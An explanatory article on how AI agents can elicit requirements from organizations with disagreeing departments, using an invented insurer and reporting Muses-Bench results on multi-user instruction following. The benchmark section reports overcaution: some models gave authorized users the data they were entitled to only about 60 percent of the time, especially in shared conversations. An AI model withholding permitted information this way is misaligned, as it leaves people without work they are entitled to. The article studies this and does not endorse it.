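# How AI Agents Can Elicit What Organizations Want When Stakeholders Disagree

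## What is requirements elicitation, and why is an organization harder to serve than one user?

Requirements elicitation means finding out what a system should achieve, by asking people, reading documents and watching how work gets done. It is part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for rather than how to build it. The term "requirements engineering" took hold in the 1990s. According to Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, software projects kept running late, going over budget and disappointing customers. Researchers repeatedly traced these failures to poor requirements, and a community with its own conferences and journals formed around the problem.

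The same problem now faces anyone who uses an AI agent, a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, to complete a task. A company that asks an agent to rewrite a procedure has usually not worked out what the new procedure should achieve, so the agent has to do the analyst's job as well as the programmer's. A company also has many stakeholders, which is what requirements engineers call people who affect a system or are affected by it, whether or not they may give it instructions. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. A hospital patient is a stakeholder in the software that schedules operations, but rarely one of its principals.

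### What a requirement is

In everyday use, a requirement can be almost anything a customer asks for. Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) gives examples including a weight limit for the computer, a delivery date and a choice of programming language. Jackson and his fellow computer scientist Pamela Zave spent much of the 1990s working on a narrower meaning. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basics better.

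Their scheme separates the machine, meaning the software and the computer it runs on, from the environment, the part of the world where people will see and judge the machine's effects. A requirement is a condition in the environment that someone wants the machine to bring about or maintain. For example, the customer for an elevator controller wants the elevator to come when somebody presses the button, which is a requirement about elevators and people that doesn't mention a computer.

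But the computer can't move the elevator car directly. It can only switch a motor on and off and read sensors in the shaft. Predicting where the car will stop takes domain knowledge, which consists of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. In Jackson's example, the sensor for a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So a controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. The rule for cutting the motor is part of a specification, a condition that involves only events shared by the machine and its environment. A programmer can therefore implement it without knowing anything about elevator shafts.

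Jackson writes the relation between the three as

$$E, S \vdash R$$

where $E$ is the domain knowledge, $S$ the specification and $R$ the requirement. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows from $E$ and $S$ by logic, with no further facts about the world slipped in along the way.

$R$ and $S$ express wishes, while $E$ consists of factual claims. Van Lamsweerde points out that people can negotiate, weaken or replace a wish, but not a fact. The two are easy to confuse in an interview, because a statement like "We always check the receipt" may describe what happens or what the speaker thinks should happen.

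### Meeting the specification and failing anyway

Steve Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) gives an example from aviation. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is very dangerous in the air, so the requirement is that pilots can engage it only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. The control software cannot sense this directly, but it can sense pulses from the wheels. The engineers therefore specify that the software enables reverse thrust if and only if the pulses are on. They rely on the domain knowledge that the pulses are on exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

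If those two facts hold, software that meets the specification also meets the requirement. The second did not hold on September 14, 1993, when a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed. One was the false assumption about the wheels, which testing the code against its specification would not have found.

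He separates two kinds of checking on this basis. Verification is checking whether the program meets the specification, and whether the specification and the domain knowledge together yield the requirement. If the statements are precise enough, both questions have objective answers that a computer could in principle find. Validation is checking whether the requirement and the domain knowledge are right about the world, which two competent people can disagree about. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, also describes validation as highly dependent on knowledge of the field. An agent that proves its code correct has dealt with verification, but it still needs information from other people for validation.

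### The activities of requirements engineering

Elicitation gathers requirements and domain knowledge from people, documents and observed work. Analysis looks for gaps, contradictions and hidden consequences in this material. In negotiation, stakeholders with conflicting wishes look for something they can all accept. Specification turns the outcome into precise statements about what the machine must do. Validation checks with stakeholders whether those statements match the world and what people meant. Change management keeps the statements up to date as the world and stakeholders' wishes change. Easterbrook stresses that these activities continue throughout a project, not just at the start.

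*Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2004 talk by van Lamsweerde, reports how effort was divided in some twenty industrial projects carried out by a university spin-off. In a typical medium-sized project, interviews took 16 percent of the work. Transcripts, summaries and research in other sources took another 27 percent, and building models of goals and operations took 33 percent. Validation, negotiation, revision and documentation together took 9 percent. These figures are a weak basis for generalizing because they come from one firm with its own modeling method, and the shares varied with the analysts' expertise and how clear the problem was at the start. Still, writing up and following up the interviews took more work than holding them, which is notable because language models do that kind of clerical work cheaply.

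### Conflict and inconsistency

Stakeholders wanting incompatible things is a different problem from documents contradicting each other, and an agent that confuses the two will look for the wrong evidence. Easterbrook (1991), in *Handling Conflict Between Domain Descriptions With Computer-Supported Negotiation*, defines conflict broadly as any interference by one party's activities with another party's activities, needs or goals. This includes both open disagreement and goals that interfere with each other before anyone has noticed. An inconsistency is a pair of descriptions that cannot both hold, whether or not anyone disagrees.

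Stakeholders can be in conflict even when their stated requirements are consistent. Easterbrook retells the case of a newly elected city manager who had promised better trash collection. Months later, citizens complained that nothing had improved. They took "improved service" to mean more frequent collection, while the manager had meant earlier, quieter and cheaper collection. A requirements document that said "improve trash collection" would have contained no contradiction, and both sides would have signed it.

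For the reverse case, take two librarians who describe to an analyst the states a book can be in. One thinks of where the book physically is, the other of whether a reader can borrow it. A returned book that nobody has shelved yet is not "on shelf" for the first librarian, but it is "available" for the second. Had both happened to use the word "available", their descriptions would have contradicted each other, though neither librarian wants anything that the other opposes. (Easterbrook himself counts even this as a conflict once the analyst needs a single answer to when a book is free to lend. His working test is whether a difference matters to anyone. The narrower usage, in which conflict needs colliding goals or an actual disagreement, keeps the two troubles apart.)

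Software methods of the time required one consistent specification. Easterbrook argued that analysts therefore adopted one party's perspective, leaving the others nowhere to record theirs, and that the hidden conflict surfaced later as confusion, dissatisfaction or people leaving the project. He proposed keeping each party's description separately, as a "viewpoint", for as long as the differences do no harm. The trash case is the more worrying of the two for an agent, because software can search documents for contradictions but will find nothing wrong with a sentence that everyone accepts and interprets differently.

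### Three difficulties, and an insurer that has all of them

Software engineers have long known that people disagree, leave needs unsaid, and change their goals. Easterbrook cites a large field study of software projects, published by Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe in 1988, that identified three main problems: knowledge of the application domain was spread thinly across people, requirements fluctuated and conflicted, and communication and coordination broke down.

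Asking more insistently does not solve the second difficulty. Any description rests on many assumptions, most of them trivial, and what is obvious to one person is an important decision to another. Easterbrook therefore recommends asking "Do you assume X?" instead of "What do you assume?", but the analyst must already have thought of X. People also have tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but do not or cannot put into words. The project itself is part of the reason goals shift. Easterbrook observes in his 2004 chapter that people who try an early prototype tend to want things they did not want before.

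The examples from here on use an invented case in which an insurer asks an AI agent to rewrite its rules for claims under 500 euros, such as those for cracked phones, lost suitcases and dented bumpers. The Service department wants fast payment, because customers judge the company by it. Fraud Control wants claims checked before they are paid. Finance wants to keep the cost of both payouts and staff hours low. Experienced claims handlers follow unwritten habits that they might not mention if asked. All of them would agree that the insurer should "handle small claims efficiently".

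Suppose the agent talks to Service first and arrives at the requirement that honest claimants get their money within two days and nobody else gets any. The agent can't observe honesty directly, but it can check whether a form is complete and a receipt is attached. It therefore specifies that the insurer pays every claim with both within two days and rejects the rest. This specification meets the requirement only with a piece of domain knowledge, namely that a claim is honest exactly when it has a complete form and a receipt. Fraud Control could immediately point out that dishonest claims can have both too. The handlers know other exceptions, such as honest people who lose receipts.

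Jackson says that domain knowledge must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and he warns that changes in human habits are especially hard to predict. In the example, a complete form and a receipt may have been a sign of honesty under the old rules, but once claimants learn that these two things guarantee payment, dishonest ones will supply them too.

### An assistant built for one user

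A human consultant at the insurer would face all the difficulties described so far, but would at least take for granted that Service and Fraud Control are different people with different concerns. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how AI assistants are usually built without this distinction, in both their conversation format and their training.

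A chat model receives its input in labeled parts, normally one for the system's standing instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant's own replies. Some formats add a label for the developer, but none of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had separate labels for several end users. If three departments write to the agent, their messages arrive as one block of user text, at best with names in front of the sentences. The model can read the names, but the format has no built-in way to mark who is speaking, what that person may decide, and which information the others may see.

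The second place is preference training, the stage in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people like. It usually relies on a reward model, a program that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$. People compare two answers, and the developers fit the numbers by maximizing the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where $y^{+}$ is the answer that a person preferred, $y^{-}$ the one that the person rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

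If 100 of the insurer's employees compare "pay at once" with "check first" and 60 prefer to pay, the best fit makes $\sigma$ of the difference in reward equal to 0.6. This puts "pay at once" ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether all 100 people were nearly indifferent or the 40 dissenters were the whole of Fraud Control and alarmed. In practice, the model's developer recruits the raters, who know nothing about the insurer. Naming the person asking in the prompt can change the reward, but when three people ask at once, the one answer they all get still has a single reward.

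Models can still handle several people. Yang and colleagues found that the best models mostly pick the right instructions when told who outranks whom, but nearly all the models they tested carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted.

Work on vague requests also often starts from a single user. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person and an AI can agree on the desired outcome. A user types "Write a TODO app", and the assistant answers with a fuller description that the user can correct. This makes sense for one user, because the person who reads the description is also the person whose wishes count. At the insurer, the corrections depend on which department the agent asks.

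AI companies recognize more than one principal. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith name three kinds: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Such layers help when the insurer's standing instructions clash with a request from one employee. But Service, Fraud Control and Finance may all be users, in which case the layers don't rank one above another. The insurer could rank its departments in the agent's instructions, but somebody there would have to settle that ranking first, and the departments may not agree on who that is.

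## Does an organization want any one thing?

If the insurer itself wanted something, the agent could treat Service, Fraud Control and Finance as witnesses who each know part of what it wants, and piece the answer together despite their disagreement. This would not work if the insurer had no such want, however many interviews the agent held. Organization theorists have disagreed since at least the 1960s about whether organizations have wants of their own, and philosophers joined the debate later. The answer affects what the agent should look for.

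### Goals that show in conduct

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) that researchers should look past an organization's official goals, which its charter and annual reports announce, to its operative goals, which it actually pursues through its working policies. The management scholar Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general" and adds that they offend nobody. One of Kerr's examples is the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care. An operative version would have to specify who pays and which other goals lose out, and fewer people would accept it. "Handle small claims efficiently" is likewise an official goal. The insurer's operative goals show in how many fraud investigators it employs and which claims they open.

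Perrow also connected operative goals to power, using hospitals as his main example. An organization needs capital, legitimacy, skills and coordination. Which need matters most depends on the organization's technology and stage of growth, and the people who meet that need gain influence over policy. Operative goals can therefore change without any change to the charter.

On this account, an organization's intent is a hidden fact. The agent should look for it in budgets, bonus schemes and past claims, and trust these over what a department head says in a meeting.

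But conduct can also reflect what nobody wanted. Kerr describes a large American insurance company that tried to reward accuracy in paying surgical claims, which it measured by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid ones usually kept quiet. Often the doctor's statement did not make clear which of two operations the patient had had, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which was another target. The rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" was unwritten, but new employees in several sections soon learned it.

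An agent that inferred the company's goals from those payments would conclude that it wanted to overpay. Kerr thinks managers hoped for accuracy but rewarded something else. But he allows that some people who set rewards get exactly what they want and deny wanting it. The payment records would look the same in both cases. The agent could show managers the pattern and ask whether they stand by it, but if they have never thought about it before, their answer is a new decision.

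*Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) raises a more radical objection, that organizations mostly act without reflection and their members supply problems, threats and goals afterwards to justify what happened. If so, someone who infers a goal from an organization's conduct may be inventing it. This seems plausible for the habits of a claims desk, but too sweeping for a bonus scheme that directors debated and voted on. An agent looking for operative goals should therefore give more weight to deliberate policies than to routine.

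### Goals as limits

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Herbert Simon questioned whether a decision needs a single goal. Gaba and Joseph, in *Content and process*, a review of research on conflict in organizations, summarize his view that the goal of an action may emerge from a series of demands the action has to satisfy, which Simon called constraints. According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, later theories in this line treat even profit as a constraint. A firm must earn some critical minimum, and once it does, other goals take priority.

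Suppose that an unchecked claim costs the insurer 4 euros to process and gets paid within two days. A manual check adds 30 euros of staff time and takes a week. Let $q$ be the share of claims that the insurer checks. Fraud Control insists on checking at least 10 percent. Service insists that at least 85 percent of claimants get an answer within two days. Finance will accept an average processing cost of no more than 10 euros. The three limits are

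$$q \ge 0.10, \qquad q \le 0.15, \qquad 4 + 30q \le 10$$

and the last one works out to $q \le 0.20$. Any share between 10 and 15 percent satisfies all three departments, although they agree on nothing else. If the agent calls low cost "the goal", it will choose 10 percent, and if it calls fraud prevention "the goal", it will choose 15. The choice of label matters only inside a narrow range that the limits have already fixed.

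Elicitation then means collecting limits, which people often find easier to state than priorities. Knowing the limits also lets the agent identify exactly which ones conflict. If Fraud Control raised its minimum to 18 percent, no share would satisfy every limit, and the agent could report that the new minimum conflicts only with Service's limit, since it would still be compatible with Finance's.

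The agent could not report who should give way, because Simon's scheme does not settle that. The limits are also less firm than they look. Service may have asked for 85 percent because it expected to bargain down to 80, and a department that knows how the agent works has good reason to present its hopes as limits. The agent needs to ask what would happen at 84 percent and whether anyone has the authority to accept it.

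### A coalition that never settles its differences

Simon's colleagues Richard Cyert and James March put conflict at the center of their theory in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their starting point: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw a firm as a coalition whose members want different things and stay together because each gets enough out of it. They argued that such a firm makes decisions by settling its conflicts only partly, which they called quasi-resolution.

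One way organizations handle conflicting goals is local rationality. Each department works on its own part of the problem by its own standards, so Fraud Control never has to weigh a stolen payout against an angry customer. Another is the acceptable-level rule, under which a department stops pressing once its results are good enough. Decisions good enough for everyone are much easier to find than decisions best for everyone. Spare money and staff, which Cyert and March called slack, also make acceptable decisions easier to find.

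The third means is sequential attention, which is dealing with conflicting goals one at a time. Complaints pile up in spring, so the insurer speeds up payments. By autumn, fraud losses have passed the level directors tolerate, so it adds checks. Nobody compares the two goals directly. An agent that read the year's decisions as evidence of one fixed set of priorities would find them contradictory, though each made sense at the time.

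The evidence for sequential attention is fairly good but mixed. In several studies that Gaba and Joseph review, firms reacted to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when a higher-priority goal was going well. But a study of airlines by Gaba and Henrich Greve found that low profits made airlines respond more strongly to poor safety records when changing their fleets. They argue that when profits and safety are both poor, managers worry about survival, and an accident could put the company out of business. Gaba and Joseph also note that this research assumes a stable ranking of goals that nobody contests. The insurer's departments are fighting over that ranking.

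Cyert and March also argued that a firm's policies come from bargaining, in which coalition members win each other's support largely through promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy over finance. At the insurer, Fraud Control might have accepted two-day payment in return for a promise that it would see every claim above 300 euros. The 300-euro threshold would then reflect that bargain rather than a considered view of risk. An agent that removed it as arbitrary would break the deal that made two-day payment possible, so it needs to ask who agreed to a rule and what they got in return.

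Cyert and March also expected departments to slant information that affects a decision, and listeners to correct for the slant. Fraud Control knows that its estimate of the fraud rate will influence the new rules, so an agent that interviews the department should also get that number from another source.

Cyert and March's claim that collectivities have no goals is too strong if it means that describing an organization as having goals is always wrong. People predict companies quite well by assuming that they have goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, call anything an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they include businesses, universities and governments. Gibbons himself thinks that organizations can be both more and less rational than their members. In the airline study, survival seems to have worked as a goal that overrode the others. But an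 insurer that wants to stay in business could adopt many rules for cracked phones, including opposite ones.

### How a group can form a view of its own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a reason to think that a group can hold views of its own, and a reason why its members' opinions do not settle what those views are. Their paper *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) starts from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

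Suppose an insurer pays a claim if and only if the policy covers the loss and the claimant has documented it. A customer with a cracked phone sends a bank statement instead of a receipt. The head of Service thinks the claim meets both conditions. The head of Fraud Control agrees that the policy covers the phone but does not accept a bank statement as proof. The head of Finance accepts the statement but thinks the policy excludes phones used for work.

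| Manager | Covered? | Documented? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | yes | yes | yes |
| Fraud Control | yes | no | no |
| Finance | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each manager's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for payment and still refuses to pay. If the managers vote only on payment, the customer gets nothing. If they vote on the two conditions and apply the company's rule to the results, the customer gets the money, although two of the three managers think this is wrong. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a raise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three employees oppose the plan, because each rejects a different one of these points.

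Majority voting is not the only culprit. List and Pettit consider every possible rule that takes the members' judgments and returns judgments for the group, and they set three conditions on it:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap judgments with each other.
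- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the members' verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

They also require the group to be as rational as its members. Its judgments must be complete, meaning that for each statement it accepts either the statement or its negation. They must also be consistent and include whatever follows from them. The theorem is that no rule meets all these demands when at least two people judge two independent statements and their conjunction.

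The insurer's case proves the result for three people. Let $C$ stand for "covered" and $D$ for "documented", so that the claim is payable exactly when $C \wedge D$ ("$C$ and $D$") is true. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many people support it. In the table, $C$, $D$ and $\neg(C \wedge D)$ ("not payable") each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept $C \wedge D$, which implies $C$, a statement it has rejected.

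The result is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining rankings. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the result as the first of many such theorems. It shows that groups can decide consistently only if they give something up, and List and Pettit go through the options.

The insurer could give up anonymity and let a director's judgments count as the company's, perhaps only when the majority votes are inconsistent. It could give up systematicity by voting only on coverage and documents and deriving the payment decision from those votes. Or it could hope that the managers' opinions form a pattern that makes the majority votes consistent. If Finance had judged the claim neither covered nor documented, for example, the managers could be ordered from lenient to strict with Fraud Control in the middle, and the majority would have matched Fraud Control's consistent view on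 every point. Discussion may produce such a pattern but is not guaranteed to.

The remaining workable option is to give up completeness and accept only statements with very broad support. With $k$ statements to vote on, the accepted statements are sure to be consistent if each needs more than $(k-1)/k$ of the votes. Here $k$ is 3, so a statement needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three managers must support it. No statement in the table has three supporters, so the insurer would have no position on the phone and the customer would still be waiting.

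Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that groups with a purpose cannot avoid the problem for long, because earlier decisions restrict later ones. Suppose the insurer resolves in January to pay all small claims within two days and in June to hire nobody. If someone then proposes in September to check every claim by hand, the earlier votes may rule it out, whatever the majority now thinks. A group that keeps its judgments consistent over time, even against its members' current votes, "collectivizes reason" in Pettit's phrase. He holds that such a group counts as having intentions of its own, and that this requires no mysterious collective consciousness.

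This gives the agent something definite to look for, the output of the company's decision procedure. But the same three managers, with the same opinions, can produce a company that intends to pay or one that does not, depending on what the chair puts to a vote. List and Pettit concede that nothing marks some statements as natural premises, so people can reasonably disagree about the procedure too. One may also doubt whether the output is an intention. Silver's *Group Action Without Group Minds* reports that theorists are divided over whether groups can have beliefs and intentions, and argues that groups can act without them because their members fill the necessary role. The agent can leave that dispute open, but it needs to know which procedure binds the company and whether anyone has used it.

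### Discovering an intent and making one

An agent discovers an organization's intent when the matter has already been settled. If the directors promised Fraud Control every claim above 300 euros, the agent can find that out, and somebody can correct a mistake about it by producing the minutes. But if nobody has considered whether a bank statement proves the purchase of a phone, there is no company view to find, though the department heads can tell the agent what they would argue for. If the agent then writes a sentence in the new rules that begins "The insurer accepts bank statements", it is making policy, even if it wrote the sentence as a summary of the interviews.

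Many real questions lie between these two. Suppose the insurer once ruled that bank statements prove the contents of a lost suitcase. The agent can point out that consistency suggests the same for phones. But Pettit's groups can also drop one of their past views when those views imply something they now reject, so the managers may decide that the suitcase ruling was a mistake. The agent can work out what the record implies, but the company decides whether to stand by it.

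Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, have begun to face the same difficulty. Korinek and Balwit divide the task into identifying the principal's goals, conveying them to the system and getting the system to act on them. The first step is hard even for one person, they observe, because a person's goals are often vague and in tension. For a company, that step can consist of a negotiation that has not happened yet. They also distinguish direct alignment, which means pursuing the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which means taking account of everyone the system affects. An agent that rejects honest customers who lost their receipts might be aligned with the insurer in the first sense and fail in the second, but neither definition determines whether the agent should follow Service or Fraud Control.

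In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying for whom. LaCroix's "principals" can include affected people who give the system no instructions. The more principals one counts, the less their wishes have in common, until they share only abstractions such as fairness and welfare. These are too coarse to direct a system, much as Perrow's official goals are too vague to direct a claims desk. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, meaning the institutions that decide whose interests count and let people contest the result.

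That seems right about the insurer, but the agent can't learn from the label "governance" whose signature it needs before it changes the rule on bank statements. LaCroix similarly complains that calling part of the problem "normative" provides no way to choose between values.

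## Whose wishes count, and who may decide?

Before the agent can get a signature on the bank-statement rule, it has to know who the rule affects and who may decide on it. These are often different people. Customers who lose their receipts can tell the agent a lot about the rule but have no authority over it. The finance director may have to approve it even if they have no opinion on receipts.

### Finding the stakeholders

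In 1997, the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published the best-known scheme for sorting stakeholders, which uses three attributes. Stakeholders have power if they can get an organization to do what it otherwise would not. They have legitimacy if people regard their claim as proper. Their claim has urgency if it matters a great deal to them and cannot wait. The more of these attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the more priority they give that stakeholder's claims. The three scholars called this priority "salience."

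During a wave of false claims, Fraud Control has power, legitimacy and urgency. The financial regulator has power and legitimacy, but no urgency until something goes wrong. A customer who needs a new phone and has lost the receipt has legitimacy and urgency, but no power. Mitchell, Agle and Wood called such stakeholders "dependent" because they need someone powerful to take up their claim.

The theory predicts whom managers will notice, and managers may overlook people they ought to notice. An agent that ranked people by salience would overlook the same people. It could instead use the scheme to look for dependent stakeholders, who are the most likely to be missing from its interviews. Urgency also seems a poor test of who is a stakeholder, since the rule on receipts matters as much to a customer who will lose a receipt next year as to one who has already lost one.

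The scheme only sorts people the analyst already knows about. *StakeNet* (2010), by Soo Ling Lim and colleagues, describes a way to find the others. The analyst asks a few known stakeholders to recommend other people and roles with a stake in the project, then asks those people the same question, and so on. The analyst then builds a network of who recommended whom and ranks people by their place in it.

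The ranking depends on the measure. Suppose the insurer's head of Service recommends the heads of Finance and Fraud Control. The head of Finance also recommends the head of Fraud Control, who recommends an experienced claims handler, who recommends the manager of an outside call center. If the agent counts recommendations, the head of Fraud Control comes first with two, and the head of Finance, the handler and the call center manager have one each. Another common measure, betweenness, counts how often a person lies on the shortest chain of recommendations between two others. The head of Fraud Control lies on four such chains, the handler on three and the head of Finance on none. Betweenness therefore ranks the handler second, which is useful because the handler leads the agent to someone no department head mentioned. But it also puts the head of Finance, who holds the budget, at the bottom,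 so it would be a bad guide to who may approve the rules.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on a system with 30,000 users. According to the software engineering blog Shape of Code, the project merged University College London's separate access systems, such as those for the library and the fitness center. The college had been using the merged system for two years when the study began, so Lim could use the complete project records, along with interviews, to build a reference list of 85 stakeholders. Lim also made the raw data available for download, and R-bloggers' *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* analyzes some of it.

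Using surveys and interviews with 68 stakeholders, Lim and colleagues report that the method found most of the people and roles it should have and ranked them accurately. It also identified a critical role that the project had overlooked, an omission that they say significantly affected the project's success.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one project at one university. The reference list came partly from people involved in the project, so anyone they all overlooked could be missing from both the list and the network. Customers are especially likely to be missed, because employees recommend people they know. Asking for roles as well as names helps, because a handler who can't name any customers who lack a receipt can still say that such customers exist.

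### What an organization chart leaves out

Research on politics in requirements work suggests that an agent should look beyond the company's organization chart, where it will probably start if it has access to the company's files. In a 2002 paper on large systems, Mark Bergman, John Leslie King and Kalle Lyytinen argued that requirements come out of a political process. In their account, a difficulty becomes a problem worth solving only when people with resources adopt it, and competing proposals become an agreed specification only when somebody uses organizational power to end the argument. Alastair Milne and Neil Maiden argued in 2012 that power and politics are an ordinary part of requirements work and that analysts should study them openly.

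The insurer's chart shows Service, Fraud Control and Finance side by side, but it leaves out who can block or evade a rule. The manager who schedules software releases can delay any new rule for half a year, and claims handlers can quietly work around a rule they dislike. The chart also leaves out motives. Service may want fast payment partly because it would take over staff from Fraud Control, in which case better fraud statistics won't end the dispute. The bargains behind existing rules are missing too, such as the promise to show Fraud Control every claim above 300 euros.

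Knowing who has influence helps the agent decide whom to interview and predict which rules will fail. But treating influence as authority would be a mistake. If the head of Fraud Control wins most arguments, she will probably win the next one. An agent that wrote her preference into the rules because of that prediction would be giving her the authority to make a decision that the company never assigned to her.

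### Having a say and having the decision

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the long-standing common law definition of agency to AI. Under this definition, a person becomes a principal when they agree that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Influence alone does not make someone a principal.

Kolt asks whether an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform may use any platform, or whether there are limits the user left unsaid. The insurer's agent has a further difficulty because department heads are themselves agents of the company, and one of them may give an instruction they have no authority to give.

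Suppose the insurer lets Fraud Control decide what counts as proof of purchase and lets Service set deadlines, but the finance director must approve any change that raises payouts by more than 100,000 euros a year. Fraud Control then decides whether to accept bank statements, with the finance director's approval if the change would exceed that limit. Service can give its view, and so can the handlers, who know how often honest customers lose receipts. For decisions about how fast to answer claimants, Service decides and Fraud Control can give its view, so no single ranking of the departments can express this arrangement.

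AI companies' published guidelines for model behavior address part of the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks rules that nobody can override first, then system-level, developer and user instructions, and then defaults that any of these can change. Text that a tool returns or a user quotes has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. This works for a single user who changes their mind. But if Service gives an instruction in the morning, Fraud Control contradicts it in the afternoon, and the system labels both as the user, Fraud Control's instruction prevails only because it came later.

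Anthropic's constitution generally gives most weight to Anthropic, then to operators and then to users, though it also protects some basic interests of users against operators. When there are several users, an operator can tell the model how to prioritize them, and one user may have authority over a project's design while another controls its resources. This arrangement fits the insurer's division of powers much better than a single ranking does, but it still relies on the operator to describe that division.

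### How well models follow a given order

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, to test whether models can serve several principals once someone has supplied the rules. They describe the agent's task as choosing an action $a$ that solves

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves user $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that user's interests. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted actions. It excludes any action that serves a lower-ranking user at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking one, and any action that reveals information to someone not entitled to it. However much an action would add to the sum, the agent may not take it if it lies outside $\mathcal{F}$.

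The weight given to each department can decide the outcome. Suppose "pay at once" is worth 10 to Service and 2 to Fraud Control, "check first" is worth 3 to Service and 9 to Fraud Control, and Finance does not care. Service and Fraud Control each have 7 points at stake, so the weighted sum favors whichever has the larger weight. Yang and colleagues state that their weights are "fixed by construction rather than elicited or learned". A model could therefore get a perfect score on Muses-Bench without being able to help find out who should prevail at the insurer.

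They tested 26 models in three scenarios. In the instruction scenario, a model receives requests from several users with authority levels from 1 to 10, chooses which to follow and carries them out. In the access scenario, it has several rounds of conversation with users while guarding a resource that only some of them may see, such as a salary database. In the meeting scenario, it has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend, asking for their availability where necessary. The table shows results, in percent, for three of the stronger models.

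| Model | Accuracy, compatible requests | Accuracy, conflicting requests | Privacy | Usefulness to authorized users | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

Some smaller models lost far more accuracy when requests conflicted, with Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from 86 to 62 percent. But conflict may not be the whole cause. Yang and colleagues reran the conflicting cases on four models, this time with only a top-ranking user's request. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and about 6 for GPT-4o-mini, but it hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two models, the requests in the conflicting set seem to have been harder even on their own.

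The access results show a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never revealed anything to unauthorized users, but it gave authorized users what they were entitled to only about 60 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84 percent, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Refusals also depend on whether other users are present. GPT-5.2 fulfilled 60 percent of authorized requests in shared conversations and over 99 percent when the authorized user was alone with it. An insurer that puts its whole staff in one shared conversation could therefore make the agent less useful to authorized employees.

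Arranging meetings is the scenario closest to elicitation, because participants may not say when they are free until the agent asks. GLM-5.3 had the best overall result, 80.1 percent. It succeeded in 85 percent of cases when everyone stated their availability at the start and in 75 percent of cases when it had to ask.

Yang and colleagues also tested four models on the same calendars with a single organizer answering for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 points. Keeping track of separate people therefore seems harder for these models than finding a free hour. The absolute success rates should be treated with some caution because another model played the participants, and using a weaker model for this lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

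### What else decides which instruction wins

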